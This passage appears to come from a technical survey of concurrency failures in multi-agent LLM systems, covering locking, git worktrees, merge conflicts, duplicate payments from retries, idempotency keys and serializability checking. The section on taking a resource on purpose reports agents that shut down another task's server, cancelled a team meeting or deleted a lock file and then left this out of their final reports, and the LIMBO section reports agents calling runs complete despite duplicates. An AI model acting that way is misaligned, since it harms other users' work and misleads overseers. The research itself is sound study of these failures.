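| Locking | Far more than 13% | 1.04 | Well above 1 | 0.81 |
| Optimistic control | Far more than 13% | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 |
| CoAgent | About 5% below serial | 1.4 | 1.15 | 0 |

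The 13% figure shows that the agents rarely avoided or repaired these conflicts on their own. It doesn't measure how often agents interfere with each other in practice, because every pair contains a deliberate conflict. The comparison between protocols is more informative. Locking and optimistic control both prevented most wrong results, but they lost nearly all the time that running two agents at once should have saved.

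All of CoAgent's remaining errors, in 5 of the 100 trials, occurred because the agent received the notice and wrongly decided that it didn't matter. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, which seems likely, but even with a small error rate, the chance of a wrong result grows with the number of notices. If an agent misjudged 5% of the notices that mattered, independently each time, a run with ten such notices would go wrong about 40% of the time. All the tests used two agents, so they don't show how well the protocol works with more.

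### When optimistic control is cheap

Khan judged optimistic control much more favourably. In his tests, checking at the end that nothing had changed made no clear difference to token use in most comparisons and added about 8% in one workload. Locking used more tokens, up to 1.6 times as many with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

After a conflict, an agent in Khan's tests loses one generation, while an agent in the CoAgent tests loses all its work on the task. The CoAgent tests were also designed to make conflicts much more common. If each attempt fails the check with probability p, independently of the others, an agent needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. That is about 1.05 attempts when p is 5% and 2 attempts when p is 50%.

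Yang and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on how often agents conflict and how much time and work are lost to waiting and retrying. They also point out that smaller transactions leave less work to redo. An agent that commits after each subtask has to redo at most one subtask. But the check then covers only what the agent read for that subtask, unless the system carries forward everything the agent still relies on from earlier ones.

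### A workspace for each agent

Coding agents mostly work in separate copies of the repository and merge their results later, instead of using either method. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, and several other products offer such copies for parallel agents.

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested how much it matters that each agent has a separate copy of the repository. In their system, CAID, a manager agent works out how the parts of a project depend on each other and assigns a part only when everything it depends on is complete. Each engineer agent works in a git worktree, a separate working copy of the same repository. The engineer runs the relevant tests and submits its changes, and the manager merges them. If git reports a conflict, the engineer that submitted the change must fetch the latest version and resolve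 the conflict.

For comparison, they put all the engineers in one shared workspace, where the manager still assigned them different files and warned them not to interfere with each other. The scores below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, and on Commit0-Lite, where they write Python libraries from scratch.

| Setup | PaperBench | Commit0-Lite |
|---|---|---|
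| Single agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Several agents, shared workspace | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Several agents, separate worktrees | 63.3% | 59.1% |

Separate worktrees did best on both benchmarks. The shared workspace did slightly worse than a single agent on PaperBench but better on Commit0-Lite, so sharing doesn't always cancel the benefit of extra agents. Geng and Neubig suggest the difference comes from how easily the work divides. A Commit0 repository shows which files depend on which, while a PaperBench manager has to work out a plan from the paper.

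I would treat the smaller gaps here as only suggestive. The paper reports two CAID runs on the same library that scored 8.7% and 34.3%, depending on whether the manager assigned anyone to one crucial file. Averages over a whole benchmark vary less than that, but a gap of 1.7 points could easily be chance. The scores also don't show which failures came from agents overwriting or misreading each other's work.

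CAID improved results, but it cost about twice as much as a single agent on PaperBench and more than four times as much on Commit0-Lite. It also took longer on both, partly because it merges changes one at a time. Adding more agents didn't always help. On Commit0-Lite, four engineers did better than either two or eight.

### Sixteen Claudes and one compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* is Carlini's first-hand account of a larger team at Anthropic. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust without a manager agent. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux kernel.

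Each agent worked on its own copy of the repository and claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git accepted the first claim to arrive, and the other agent had to choose a different task. This locked the task but not the code, so agents with different tasks could still change the same files. Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent but Claude could resolve them.

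The arrangement worked while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to divide among themselves, but it stopped working when they began to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one huge task. All of them ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

Carlini changed the test instead of improving the locks, which would have prevented the overwriting but left fifteen agents with nothing to do. The new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with the established compiler GCC, and only the rest with Claude's compiler. Different agents then saw different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again.

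### How often agents' changes collide

Merge conflicts are the only kind of interference between agents for which large datasets exist. Coding agents usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that someone can review before merging into the main code. Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. Nearly all of these overlaps were between pull requests from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex.

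They then took one overlapping pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two changes. *AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) instead checked whether each pull request conflicted with its target branch. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) followed up the pairwise study with a larger set of pairs that changed some of the same source files.

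| Study | What was merged | Textual conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 601 pairs from the same agent product | 19.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | 115 pairs from different agent products | 41.7% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 5,936 pairs with source files in common | 21.1% |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | 107,026 pull requests, each with its own target branch | 27.67% |

The 27.67% comes from a skewed sample. It covers only pull requests that were still open or that developers had closed without merging, so it leaves out the successful ones. Conflicts became more common as changes grew, from about 10% for changes of around two lines to nearly 30% for changes of around 25 lines.

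In the follow-up, Subramanian and colleagues no longer claim that mixing products causes more conflicts, despite the large gap between same-product and different-product pairs. Repositories that use several products may differ in other ways from those that use one. Among 60 repositories with a usable pair of each kind, the conflict rates were 28.3% for same-product pairs and 43.3% for different-product pairs, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.078).

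Subramanian and colleagues also found that assigning separate files does not always prevent conflicts. Of the 167 conflicts in the original sample, 79 (47.3%) involved two pull requests whose authors had changed no file in common. This can happen because a git branch contains both its author's changes and everything in the main code when the branch began. If one agent starts from Monday's code and another from Friday's, the second branch includes a week of other people's changes, which may collide with the first agent's work. When the researchers rebuilt such pairs from a common starting point, all 48 that they could reconstruct merged cleanly.

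A merge conflict is a safeguard working as intended. When two changes touch the same place, Git reports a conflict instead of picking one, much as a version check rejects an outdated write. Many conflicts are also easy to settle. In a sample of 162 conflicts, Subramanian and colleagues compared each conflicting passage with the version the developers eventually kept. For 76.2% of the passages they could locate, that version was one side, the other side, or both together.

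So conflict rates are a poor measure of how often agents harm each other's work, because they include trivial clashes and leave out the renamed function, which merges cleanly. They do show that overlapping work is normal for coding agents, so silent failures have many chances to occur.

One remedy is to delay work that is likely to overlap. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this on the histories of 97 repositories. Handling one pull request at a time removed every overlap between files but typically made the work as a whole take 167% longer. Delaying only the pull requests that a model expected to overlap removed about 92% of the overlaps and added 65% to the total time. Prediction and delay may not be worthwhile for textual conflicts alone, since a trial merge typically takes 0.02 seconds.

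### Coordination or concurrency?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures usually blamed on poor communication between agents are concurrency failures. Their main statistic comes from MAST, a catalogue of multi-agent failures by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), who examined seven agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Yang and colleagues say that one of MAST's three categories, "inter-agent misalignment", accounts for 36.9% of failures, and that its root cause is stale reads and inconsistent state. Lyu and colleagues cite the same category as evidence that failures like the canary's are already widespread.

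Khan reads the catalogue differently, as a record of failures of thinking and coordination from which concurrency failures are largely absent.

The catalogue itself mostly supports Khan. In its latest version, inter-agent misalignment consists of six kinds of failure, which together make up about 32% of the total:

- an agent resets the conversation
- an agent fails to ask for clarification
- the work drifts away from the task
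- an agent withholds information
- an agent ignores another's input
- an agent's actions don't match its reasoning

None of these is a stale read or a lost update. The most common, the mismatch between reasoning and action, can happen to an agent working alone. Races are also unlikely in some of the frameworks. MetaGPT, one of the seven, is on Lyu and colleagues' list of systems that run one agent at a time.

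A few of the failures given these labels may in fact be races. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which agent A announces a plan, agent B sends a correction, and agent C starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. Someone reading the transcript afterwards might well record that C ignored B's input. To tell the difference, they would need to know when the correction reached C, and a transcript that lists messages in sequence may not show that.

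Other researchers attribute failures in this category to different causes. *ToMAS* (2026) treats them as failures to keep track of what other agents know and intend. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) observes that the catalogue draws on systems with a shared workspace and a shared orchestrator, the program that directs the agents. It also notes that several of the catalogue's failures can't occur when each agent keeps its own context. Because the category fits so many explanations, its total doesn't show how many failures any one of them accounts for.

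Yang and colleagues quote stronger evidence from another benchmark, Silo-Bench, where 37.2% of failures were premature submissions. They attribute these to the lack of a barrier, a point at which every agent must wait for the others. An agent that answers before the other agents' results arrive does fail because of the order of events, but if it has information that those results are coming, answering early is also a plain mistake.

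Their argument about design doesn't depend on any of these percentages. They limit it to systems in which agents share something that can change while a model is producing its output, and the canary case shows that such systems can fail without a reasoning error. The 36.9% figure doesn't measure what share of real failures happen this way.

### Taking a resource on purpose

Agents can also knowingly disrupt each other's work. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 268 cases in which an agent needs something that another task is already using, such as a network port, a graphics processor or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing task failed.

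In one run, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job, found a model server using the graphics processor, and shut the server down. In another, Qwen3.8-Max needed a room for eight people, so it cancelled a recurring team meeting and took the slot. Neither agent mentioned this in its final report.

In these failures, as in the canary's, one task damages another and everyone reports success. The canary agents had no sign of a conflict when they acted. In ClashBench, the other task is already running when the agent starts, and the agent explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. It interfered on purpose in 68.5% of those. Cancelling the meeting is not an interleaving-dependent failure, because the booking was complete before the agent began. Shutting down the server does require the two tasks to overlap, but a tester can expose that failure without special timing by starting the server first.

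The remedies differ as well, because checking the resource again doesn't help an agent that already knows it is in use. Asking the agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate only to 38.2%. Xie and colleagues recommend restricting what agents have permission to stop or delete.

Their results also show that a lock doesn't protect shared state from an agent that can remove it. When one agent found that another process had locked a git repository, it deleted the lock file and carried on. In the cases that involved locks and reservations, agents completed their own task in a way that harmed the other party 54.5% of the time.

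## Retries that race with the original call

An agent that works alone and makes one call at a time can still race with itself. When a call times out, the agent can't tell whether the request got lost, has already taken effect or is still on its way. If the agent retries and both requests go through, the call executes twice. This is harmless if the call is idempotent, meaning that executing it several times has the same effect as executing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but charging a card isn't.

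A tool call can succeed even though the client reports a timeout. In the LiveKit support thread *MCP tool timeout error even though tool calls succeed*, a developer's agent told its user that a task had failed because the calendar tools had timed out, but Google Calendar had created the events. A client can also miss a success when the connection drops, because the July 2026 version of MCP doesn't let it resume a broken response stream and receive the rest of the reply.

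### A payment that goes through twice

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier $1,200. Its first request reaches an overloaded server, and the harness stops waiting after 30 seconds.

| Time | Agent | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | requests the payment | puts the request in a queue |
| 30 s | gets a timeout | |
| 35 s | lists recent payments and finds none | |
| 40 s | requests the payment again | a faster server takes the request |
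| 41 s | gets a confirmation and reports success | pays $1,200 |
| 90 s | | reaches the first request and pays another $1,200 |

The agent was careful. It looked before paying again, and the list it saw was correct at the time.

The agent's recovery from a timeout can run concurrently with the first payment request. Recovery can't begin until the agent has sent the request, so in the only possible serial order the request finishes first. The agent then checks for the payment, finds it, and stops. It pays twice only if it checks after sending the request but before the payment goes through, so the failure depends on the interleaving. An agent that retries without checking has an ordinary bug that doesn't depend on the interleaving, because it would pay twice in the serial order too.

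A mock tool, which stands in for a real service during tests, usually makes the change and returns the result in one step. The call never times out and the payment is visible as soon as the agent requests it, so repeating the test will never produce the trace above.

Making the mock return timeouts helps only partly. If the mock always either makes the payment before the timeout or never makes it, an agent that checks for the payment before retrying gets the right answer and passes. To expose the race, the mock has to complete the payment after the agent has checked.

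### What may have happened to the first call

| First call | Agent repeats it without looking | Agent looks first |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran | Correct | Correct |
| It ran, but the reply got lost | Duplicate | Correct |
| It stopped partway | Duplicates the finished part | Correct if it sends only the missing part |
| It ran, but the effect isn't visible yet | Duplicate | Duplicate if it looks too soon |
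| It is still on its way | Duplicate | Duplicate if it looks too soon |

Only the last two rows depend on timing once the agent looks first. A lost acknowledgement, in the second row, is an ordinary fault that a test can reproduce one step at a time. Partial completion is too. If a batch of four database rows stops after two, repeating the whole batch leaves six rows, and nothing else has to happen in between. (If the batch is still running when the agent looks, the last row applies instead.)

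Delayed visibility happens because many services answer reads from a copy that lags behind the original. The payment has gone through, but the list doesn't show it for another two minutes. The reasoning is the same as for the late payment if we count updating the copy as the last step of the first call.

### Nine models and a ledger

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how agents handle these situations. Li built LIMBO, a sandbox with six simulated services for social media posts, billing, tickets, email, database rows and software deployments. It has twelve kinds of task, such as billing several customers or announcing a release. Each faulted run attaches one of twelve faults to a particular write, so every model faces the same situation. The agent sees the same timeout whether or not the request has run.

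The agent can read the current state, wait on a simulated clock, or ask a simulated operator who knows what happened. A program then counts the effects recorded in a ledger. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

The study has 25,930 runs in all. The main comparison used nine models in a minimal harness, and the table shows how often they caused duplicates:

| Model | Lost reply, misleading error or partial batch | Request takes effect after 90 s |
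|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% |

When the only fault was a lost reply, the first six models caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they almost always checked whether the original call had worked before retrying. When the original call could take effect late, they still checked first but caused duplicates in 56% of runs. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 posted an announcement on LinkedIn, got a timeout, found no post in the list and posted again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first request. Given the same fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator instead of posting again, so the announcement appeared once.

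Agents rarely noticed the damage. In 90% of the 1,279 runs that contained a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Li injected the faults, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents cause duplicates in practice. The intervals are also wide because there were only twelve kinds of task. For GPT-6 Astra's 25%, the interval runs from 13 to 42%. Every instruction also asked the agent to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates rose from 58 to 71% with late effects, and from 12 to 22% with faults that the agent can resolve by checking.

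### Model, harness or tool contract

Li also estimated how much each factor helps explain which runs contain duplicates. A tool's contract here means whether it accepts a key that identifies repeated requests, and how well an agent can read back the tool's effects.

| Share of what the analysis explains | Faults that a look can resolve | Faults that it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
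| Kind of fault | 18% | 10% |

The right-hand column combines late effects with redelivery, in which the network delivers one request twice. With redelivery, the agent sees an ordinary success and has nothing to react to, and eight of the nine models had duplicate rates of 74 or 75%. Including redelivery therefore makes the choice of model look less important. With late effects alone, the first six models' duplicate rates ranged from 25 to 72%, so the choice of model probably matters more there than the 8% suggests. Li split the results into two columns after registering the analysis plan. The planned analysis, which pooled all these faults, attributed 36% to the contract and 9% to the model.

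In a separate experiment with strong models, the harness accounted for 3% of what the analysis explained for the first group of faults and 0% for the second. Duplicate rates were 26% to 30% in Copilot CLI, Hermes, Codex CLI and the minimal harness. Li limited all of them to the sandbox's tools and gave them similar instructions, which removed some of their usual differences.

A harness has a much larger effect if it retries calls itself. When Li added automatic retries of the kind found in many client libraries, the share of runs in which every effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the duplicate happened before the model saw any error. According to Composio's *Tool Execution Retries*, the company's current libraries avoid this by no longer automatically repeating non-idempotent writes after timeouts, rate limits or server errors.

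### Asking what became of the request

A status query asks the service about the original request:

1. The agent sends the request with an identifier it has chosen itself, since one issued by the service could get lost with the reply.
2. After a timeout, it asks for the status of that identifier.
3. If the request has succeeded, the agent stops. If it has failed for good, the agent sends it again. If it is still running, the agent waits and asks again.

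Many services offer only a list or a search. "Not found" can then mean that the request failed, is still running, or has succeeded without showing up yet. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a rule for when a retry is justified. Let W be the set of situations consistent with everything the agent knows. A retry is justified if

the service guarantees that repeating this request has no second effect, or in every w in W the first request has ended without an effect

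An empty list doesn't meet the second condition if the request may still be running.

Li proves that an agent can't always avoid duplicates by checking whether the original request ran before retrying. Suppose a service has no protection against repeats, and the original request either never runs or runs after a delay of δ. An agent that always completes the task within T seconds of the timeout has to retry in the first case. If reads lag by λ seconds and δ is greater than T + λ, the agent can't tell the two cases apart before it retries, so it also retries in the second case and causes a duplicate.

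An agent that knows the longest possible delay can avoid this by waiting for that delay plus the read lag before it looks. Agents tended to start the wait from the wrong moment. All 123 that waited at least a minute before retrying a late request caused a duplicate, nearly always on services with lagging reads. In LIMBO, the Sent folder lags by up to two minutes. Suppose an email goes out 90 seconds after the request and takes the full two minutes to appear in the folder, at 210 seconds. An agent that gets a timeout at 30 seconds and then waits two minutes looks at 150 seconds, when the email has been sent but isn't yet in the folder.

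Li also had the harness enforce the wait, with a fixed delay of 90 seconds and with delays from 40 seconds to two hours:

| Policy | Exactly once, fixed delay | Exactly once, varying delay | Average simulated time, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute, then look | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 5 minutes, then look | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then look | not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
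| Every write accepts a key, and the harness attaches one | 93% | 94% | 1.5 min |

Waiting works very well if the delay is short and known. Few services publish such a limit.

A misleading read can be worse than no read at all. For the six strongest models, the duplicate rate was about 30% on non-idempotent writes they could read back and 13% on writes they could not. When they could not read a write back, they usually asked the operator.

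### Checking for the intended result

An agent can instead check whether the world is in the state it wanted. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper that works like this:

1. A developer writes down the intended result, for example that the customer is active and has an activation date.
2. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits briefly and checks for that result.
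3. If the result is there, the wrapper reports success. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again. If the result is missing, it repeats the call with the same key.

Li describes this as a test of one model on two tasks, and the study confirms it. Gemini Flash-Lite activated customers and recorded invoices in 300 simulated runs, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and method. At the highest fault level, the simulator used a 35% probability of a timeout after the request had gone out. The table shows the share of runs with duplicates:

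| Fault level | Customers: retry only | Customers: wrapper | Invoices: retry only | Invoices: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The paper's summary of its results calls the reduction significant in every setting, but the p-values for customers at the low and medium levels are 0.0502 and 0.0622. A bigger problem is that the prompt told the retry-only agent not to check anything and not to use keys, so its results don't show what the model would do by default. Li ran a similar wrapper with four newer models. For the three strongest, the share of runs in which every effect happened exactly once changed by at most one percentage point, probably because these models already checked before retrying.

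A smaller test suggests that retrying causes some of the remaining duplicates. Agents that checked and never retried caused duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for retrying alone. The difference between 20% and 28% may be due to chance.

The check fails if its condition is too loose, such as "the invoice exists", which is true even if the amount is missing. The check can also mistake someone else's work for the agent's own, such as a colleague's identical payment for another order. Lecture slides from UT Austin suggest giving each effect a fixed marker, such as a task number hidden in the text of a pull request, and creating the pull request only if a search for that marker finds nothing. The marker identifies whose effect it is, but the search can still miss a call that hasn't taken effect yet.

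An agent that can see the state may still be unable to repair it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) interrupted four workflows halfway through a change. Checking before retrying rescued one of them, where the agent could see the half-built cloud service and continue from there. It failed on the other three. In one of those, an interrupted git command had left a lock file that blocked the next attempt.

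### One key for every attempt

An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* describe how this works in the first version of the company's payment interface:

1. The client generates a random key, saves it, and sends it with the payment.
2. When the payment starts to execute, the server links the result to the key.
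3. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the saved result and doesn't pay again.
4. If the first request is still executing, the server returns a conflict error. The client waits and tries again with the same key.
5. If the key arrives with different details, such as another amount, the server refuses the request.

In the $1,200 example, the second request would make the payment at 41 seconds. When the service reached the first request at 90 seconds, it would recognise the key and return the saved result. The protection works in either order, so the agent doesn't have to know which request the service will process first.

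When Li made every non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key, agents used one in 98% of runs without help from the harness. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% with late effects and from 74% to 7% with redelivery. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated under the original key led to a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those led to duplicates. In two cases the model invented a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both led to duplicates.

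Idempotency keys help only if the service recognises them. Sah and colleagues attached keys to the writes in twelve workflows, but only three of the services recognised them. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, adding keys raised the recovery rate after a lost reply from 21% to 33%, counting only tasks the agent could complete when no fault occurred. When all twelve services recognised keys, the rate was 97% and there were no duplicates.

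Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours and advises clients not to retry after that until they have found out what happened. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes, so an agent that retries with the same key after 40 minutes can still cause a second effect.

Handling partial completion takes more than recognising the key. In the four interrupted workflows, agents with a key for each call never recovered. But LIMBO's batches resume where they stopped when the same key arrives, and none led to duplicates. Similarly, Stripe's first interface returns the saved result even if it was a server error, while its second tries to finish the incomplete work.

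### Who should choose the key

A model may pick the wrong key even when the right one is in front of it. In *RetryBench*, each prompt describes a timeout, a lookup that found nothing but may be out of date, and the key of the original request. The model then makes a single decision. Liu, Liu and Lu added a second, useless key to some prompts and varied its description. GPT-5.6 Luna chose correctly this often:

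| Description of the useless key | Correct retries |
|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 |

With the last description, Luna used the wrong key 11 times and left the task unresolved 19 times. There were 27 correct retries out of 120 with three similar phrases, compared with 113 with three neutral ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time with the first set of descriptions.

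In a second test without keys, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. Together the two tests cover 1,728 decisions but only four software tasks. The models had their reasoning turned off and no chance to look again. The tests show that wording can change the decision, but they don't measure how often agents meet a misleading key.

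The harness can avoid this by choosing the key itself. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. That works if the harness saves the key for later attempts. If it recomputes the key after a restart, the retry may fall into the next time interval and get a different key.

*Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes another weakness of keys based on a call's contents. If the model rewords the memo on a payment, the retry gets a new key and the customer pays twice. The service also merges two identical calls into one, even when both are needed. The post recommends building the key from the run's identifier and the step's position in the agent's plan. The harness then has to recognise when a new tool call is another attempt at an old step, which is difficult if the model made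 the call without labelling it a retry.

Harness designers should also be careful about what messages the model receives. One of Li's guards included a notice that it would check before any identical retry. When effects arrived late, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in only 3% of runs, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Neither the guard's check nor the model's own could detect a request that was still on its way.

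## Judging a recorded run: serial equivalence and other tests of correctness

A concurrency test needs an oracle, a way to recognise a bad result, as well as a way to produce the bad order of events. In the canary case, both agents reported success and the cluster raised no alarm, so a test that checked only for error messages would have passed.

### What a history has to record

A history is the recorded sequence of reads and writes in a run, including who made each one and when. For tool calls, a useful entry records the agent, what it read or wrote, the version it saw or created, and when the call began and ended. Both times are needed to show which calls overlapped, because overlapping calls may have taken effect in either order.

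Antithesis' *A distributed systems reliability glossary*, written with the database-testing project Jepsen, distinguishes definite errors, where the operation certainly did not happen, from indefinite errors, where it may have happened or may still happen later. The timeout on the $1,200 payment was an indefinite error. If the harness logs it as "failed", no operation in the log accounts for the payment that arrives at 90 seconds. The log should leave the end of such a call open, and the checker has to allow for every possible outcome.

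### Three dependencies and a graph

Database theory uses three kinds of dependency to work out which activity must come first:

| Dependency | What happened | Who must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Read-from | One activity read a version that another wrote | The writer |
| Write-order | One activity wrote a version and another wrote the next one | The earlier writer |
| Antidependency | One activity read a version and another wrote the next one | The reader |

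The antidependency is the least obvious. If B read geo's old image and A then replaced it, B did not see A's change, so any serial order that explains what B saw must put B before A.

A precedence graph has one node for each activity and an arrow from the one that must come first to the one that must come later. If the arrows form a cycle, no serial order satisfies them all. If there is no cycle, any order that follows the arrows is a serial order with the same result. This is the graph of the canary case:

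```
     A listed the deployments before B added geo-canary
 A  ---------------------------------------------------->  B
 A  <----------------------------------------------------  B
     B read geo's image before A replaced it
```

A must come before B and B before A, so the run matches neither serial order.

The upper arrow is there because A read a set, "all deployments", before B added a new member to it (a "phantom" in database terminology). The log must show that A asked for all deployments. If it records only the three faulty ones that A found, the arrow disappears.

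The tester also has to decide what counts as one activity. If every tool call is its own activity, the canary graph has four nodes for the calls above, with one arrow from A's list to B's create and another from B's read to A's fix. The graph has no cycle because each call executed correctly on its own. The cycle appears only when all of A's calls form one activity and all of B's form another. For the same reason, a database can meet all its transaction guarantees while the agents using it double-book a room.

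Serializability is attractive as an oracle because you can check it without knowing the application. *Linearizability versus Serializability* explains that if each activity on its own leaves the data correct, any serializable run of them does too.

### Whole activities or single operations

Linearizability is a related standard that Jepsen defines for single operations on one object. Each operation must appear to happen in one step, and an operation that ends before another begins must take effect first. Serializability covers whole activities and many objects, but doesn't require the serial order to match real time.

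The following history is serializable but not linearizable. The trip date starts as 14 June.

| Time | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 s | The user changes the date to 21 June | Done |
| 5 to 6 s | An agent reads the date from a copy that lags behind | 14 June |

The serial order "agent reads, then user writes" would produce both results, so the history is serializable. It isn't linearizable, because the write had finished four seconds before the read began. Jepsen's *Serializability* points out that under serializability alone, a database could even answer every read as if it were still empty, by placing all the reads at the start of the order.

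In the bank balance example, by contrast, the individual operations were linearizable, because each read returned the current balance and each write took effect immediately. But the two activities, "add 10" and "add 20", were not serializable, because they left a balance of 120 instead of 130. A storage service can therefore pass a linearizability test and still let agents lose updates.

Jepsen's *Strong Serializability* describes a standard that combines the two by requiring a serial order of whole activities that respects real time. It suits most tests of agents, since an agent that starts after another has finished should see the earlier agent's work.

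Some of the stale-context failures described earlier pass even this standard. In Khan's flight example, the booking and the date change overlap, so "the agent books, then the user moves the trip" is a permitted order, and it produces the same booking and trip date as the recorded run. The graph has only one arrow, from the booking to the date change, so it has no cycle. The shop agent's wrong answer about free shipping passes in the same way.

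To catch these failures, a tester needs a rule that refers to time, such as "the booking must use the date in force when the agent sends it". Both serial orders satisfy this rule, but the interleaved run breaks it. Khan's stale-generation condition is one such rule.

### How Jepsen reconstructs the order

Jepsen tests databases from the outside. Many clients send transactions at once while the test injects faults such as crashes and network failures, and a checker then examines what the clients recorded. The clients don't see the order in which the database applied their writes, so if one client sets x to 1 and another sets it to 2, their records alone don't show which write came first.

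Kingsbury and Alvaro (2020), in *Elle*, solved this by choosing the test data carefully. In Elle's most informative test, every write appends a number to a list, and no two writes to the same list use the same number. The checker then works like this:

1. A number in a list identifies the transaction that wrote it, which gives the read-from dependencies.
2. The sequence of numbers in the list gives the write order.
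3. If a transaction read the list before a certain number appeared, it must precede the transaction that added that number. This gives the antidependencies.
4. The checker draws the graph and searches for a cycle.

They found this case in the database TiDB:

| Transaction | What the client recorded |
|---|---|
| T1 | Read [2, 1], then appended 4 |
| T2 | Appended 5 |
| T3 | Read [2, 1, 5, 4] |

T1 didn't see the 5 that T2 added, so T1 must come before T2. But that 5 comes before T1's 4 in the final list, so T2 must also come before T1, and no serial order satisfies both. The cause was an automatic retry in TiDB, which applied the writes again when two transactions conflicted and ignored the conflict. Turning this feature off revealed a second, undocumented retry mechanism that was also on by default.

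Unique numbers also expose repeated writes. If a number appears twice in a list, the client or the database has executed the same append twice. If an append times out but its number appears in a later read, the append took effect. If nobody reads the list afterwards, we don't know whether it did.

Kingsbury and Alvaro prove that any database violation Elle reports must be real, regardless of what happened out of the clients' sight. Elle can miss violations when the records are incomplete, but it found faults in all four databases they tested. The proof covers Elle's method and doesn't guarantee that the software implements it correctly. In October 2026, Jepsen announced on its *Distributed Systems Safety Research* page a fix for a major safety bug in Elle's test for values that clients overwrite instead of appending to.

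Elle can check hundreds of thousands of transactions in tens of seconds. Knossos, an older Jepsen checker for linearizability, often ran out of time or memory after a few hundred, because c concurrent operations can have up to c! orders. Agent runs typically contain tens or hundreds of calls, so checking speed is unlikely to be a problem, but getting a complete log is difficult.

Testers of agents have an advantage over testers of databases because they often supply the calendar or file store themselves. The store can attach a version number to every read and write, so the checker doesn't have to infer their order. With a real web service, ETags can provide some of this version information.

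Elle handles reads of individual objects but not reads of a set, so it would miss the canary's upper arrow. This gap matters for agents, though a tester can work around it by treating the list of deployments as an object that changes whenever someone adds or removes a deployment. But every new deployment then conflicts with every earlier listing, including listings it doesn't affect.

### Happens-before race detection

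Testers of multithreaded programs commonly use a different method, which asks whether anything forced two accesses into their order. Al Thokair, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Race Detection with O(1) Samples*, give the standard definition. Event e₁ happens before event e₂ if e₁ comes earlier in the run and one of these holds:

- the same thread performed both
- e₁ releases a lock that e₂ acquires
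- a chain of such steps leads from e₁ to e₂

Two accesses conflict if different threads touch the same memory location and at least one of them writes. A race is a conflicting pair in which neither access happens before the other.

In a log of tool calls, agents take the place of threads, and a message that an agent waits for can take the place of a lock. Detectors track the order of events with vector clocks, which are lists with one counter per agent. Each agent raises its own counter at every event. When it receives a message, it also raises any of its other counters that are lower than the sender's to match them. One event happens before another if none of its counters is higher than the other event's.

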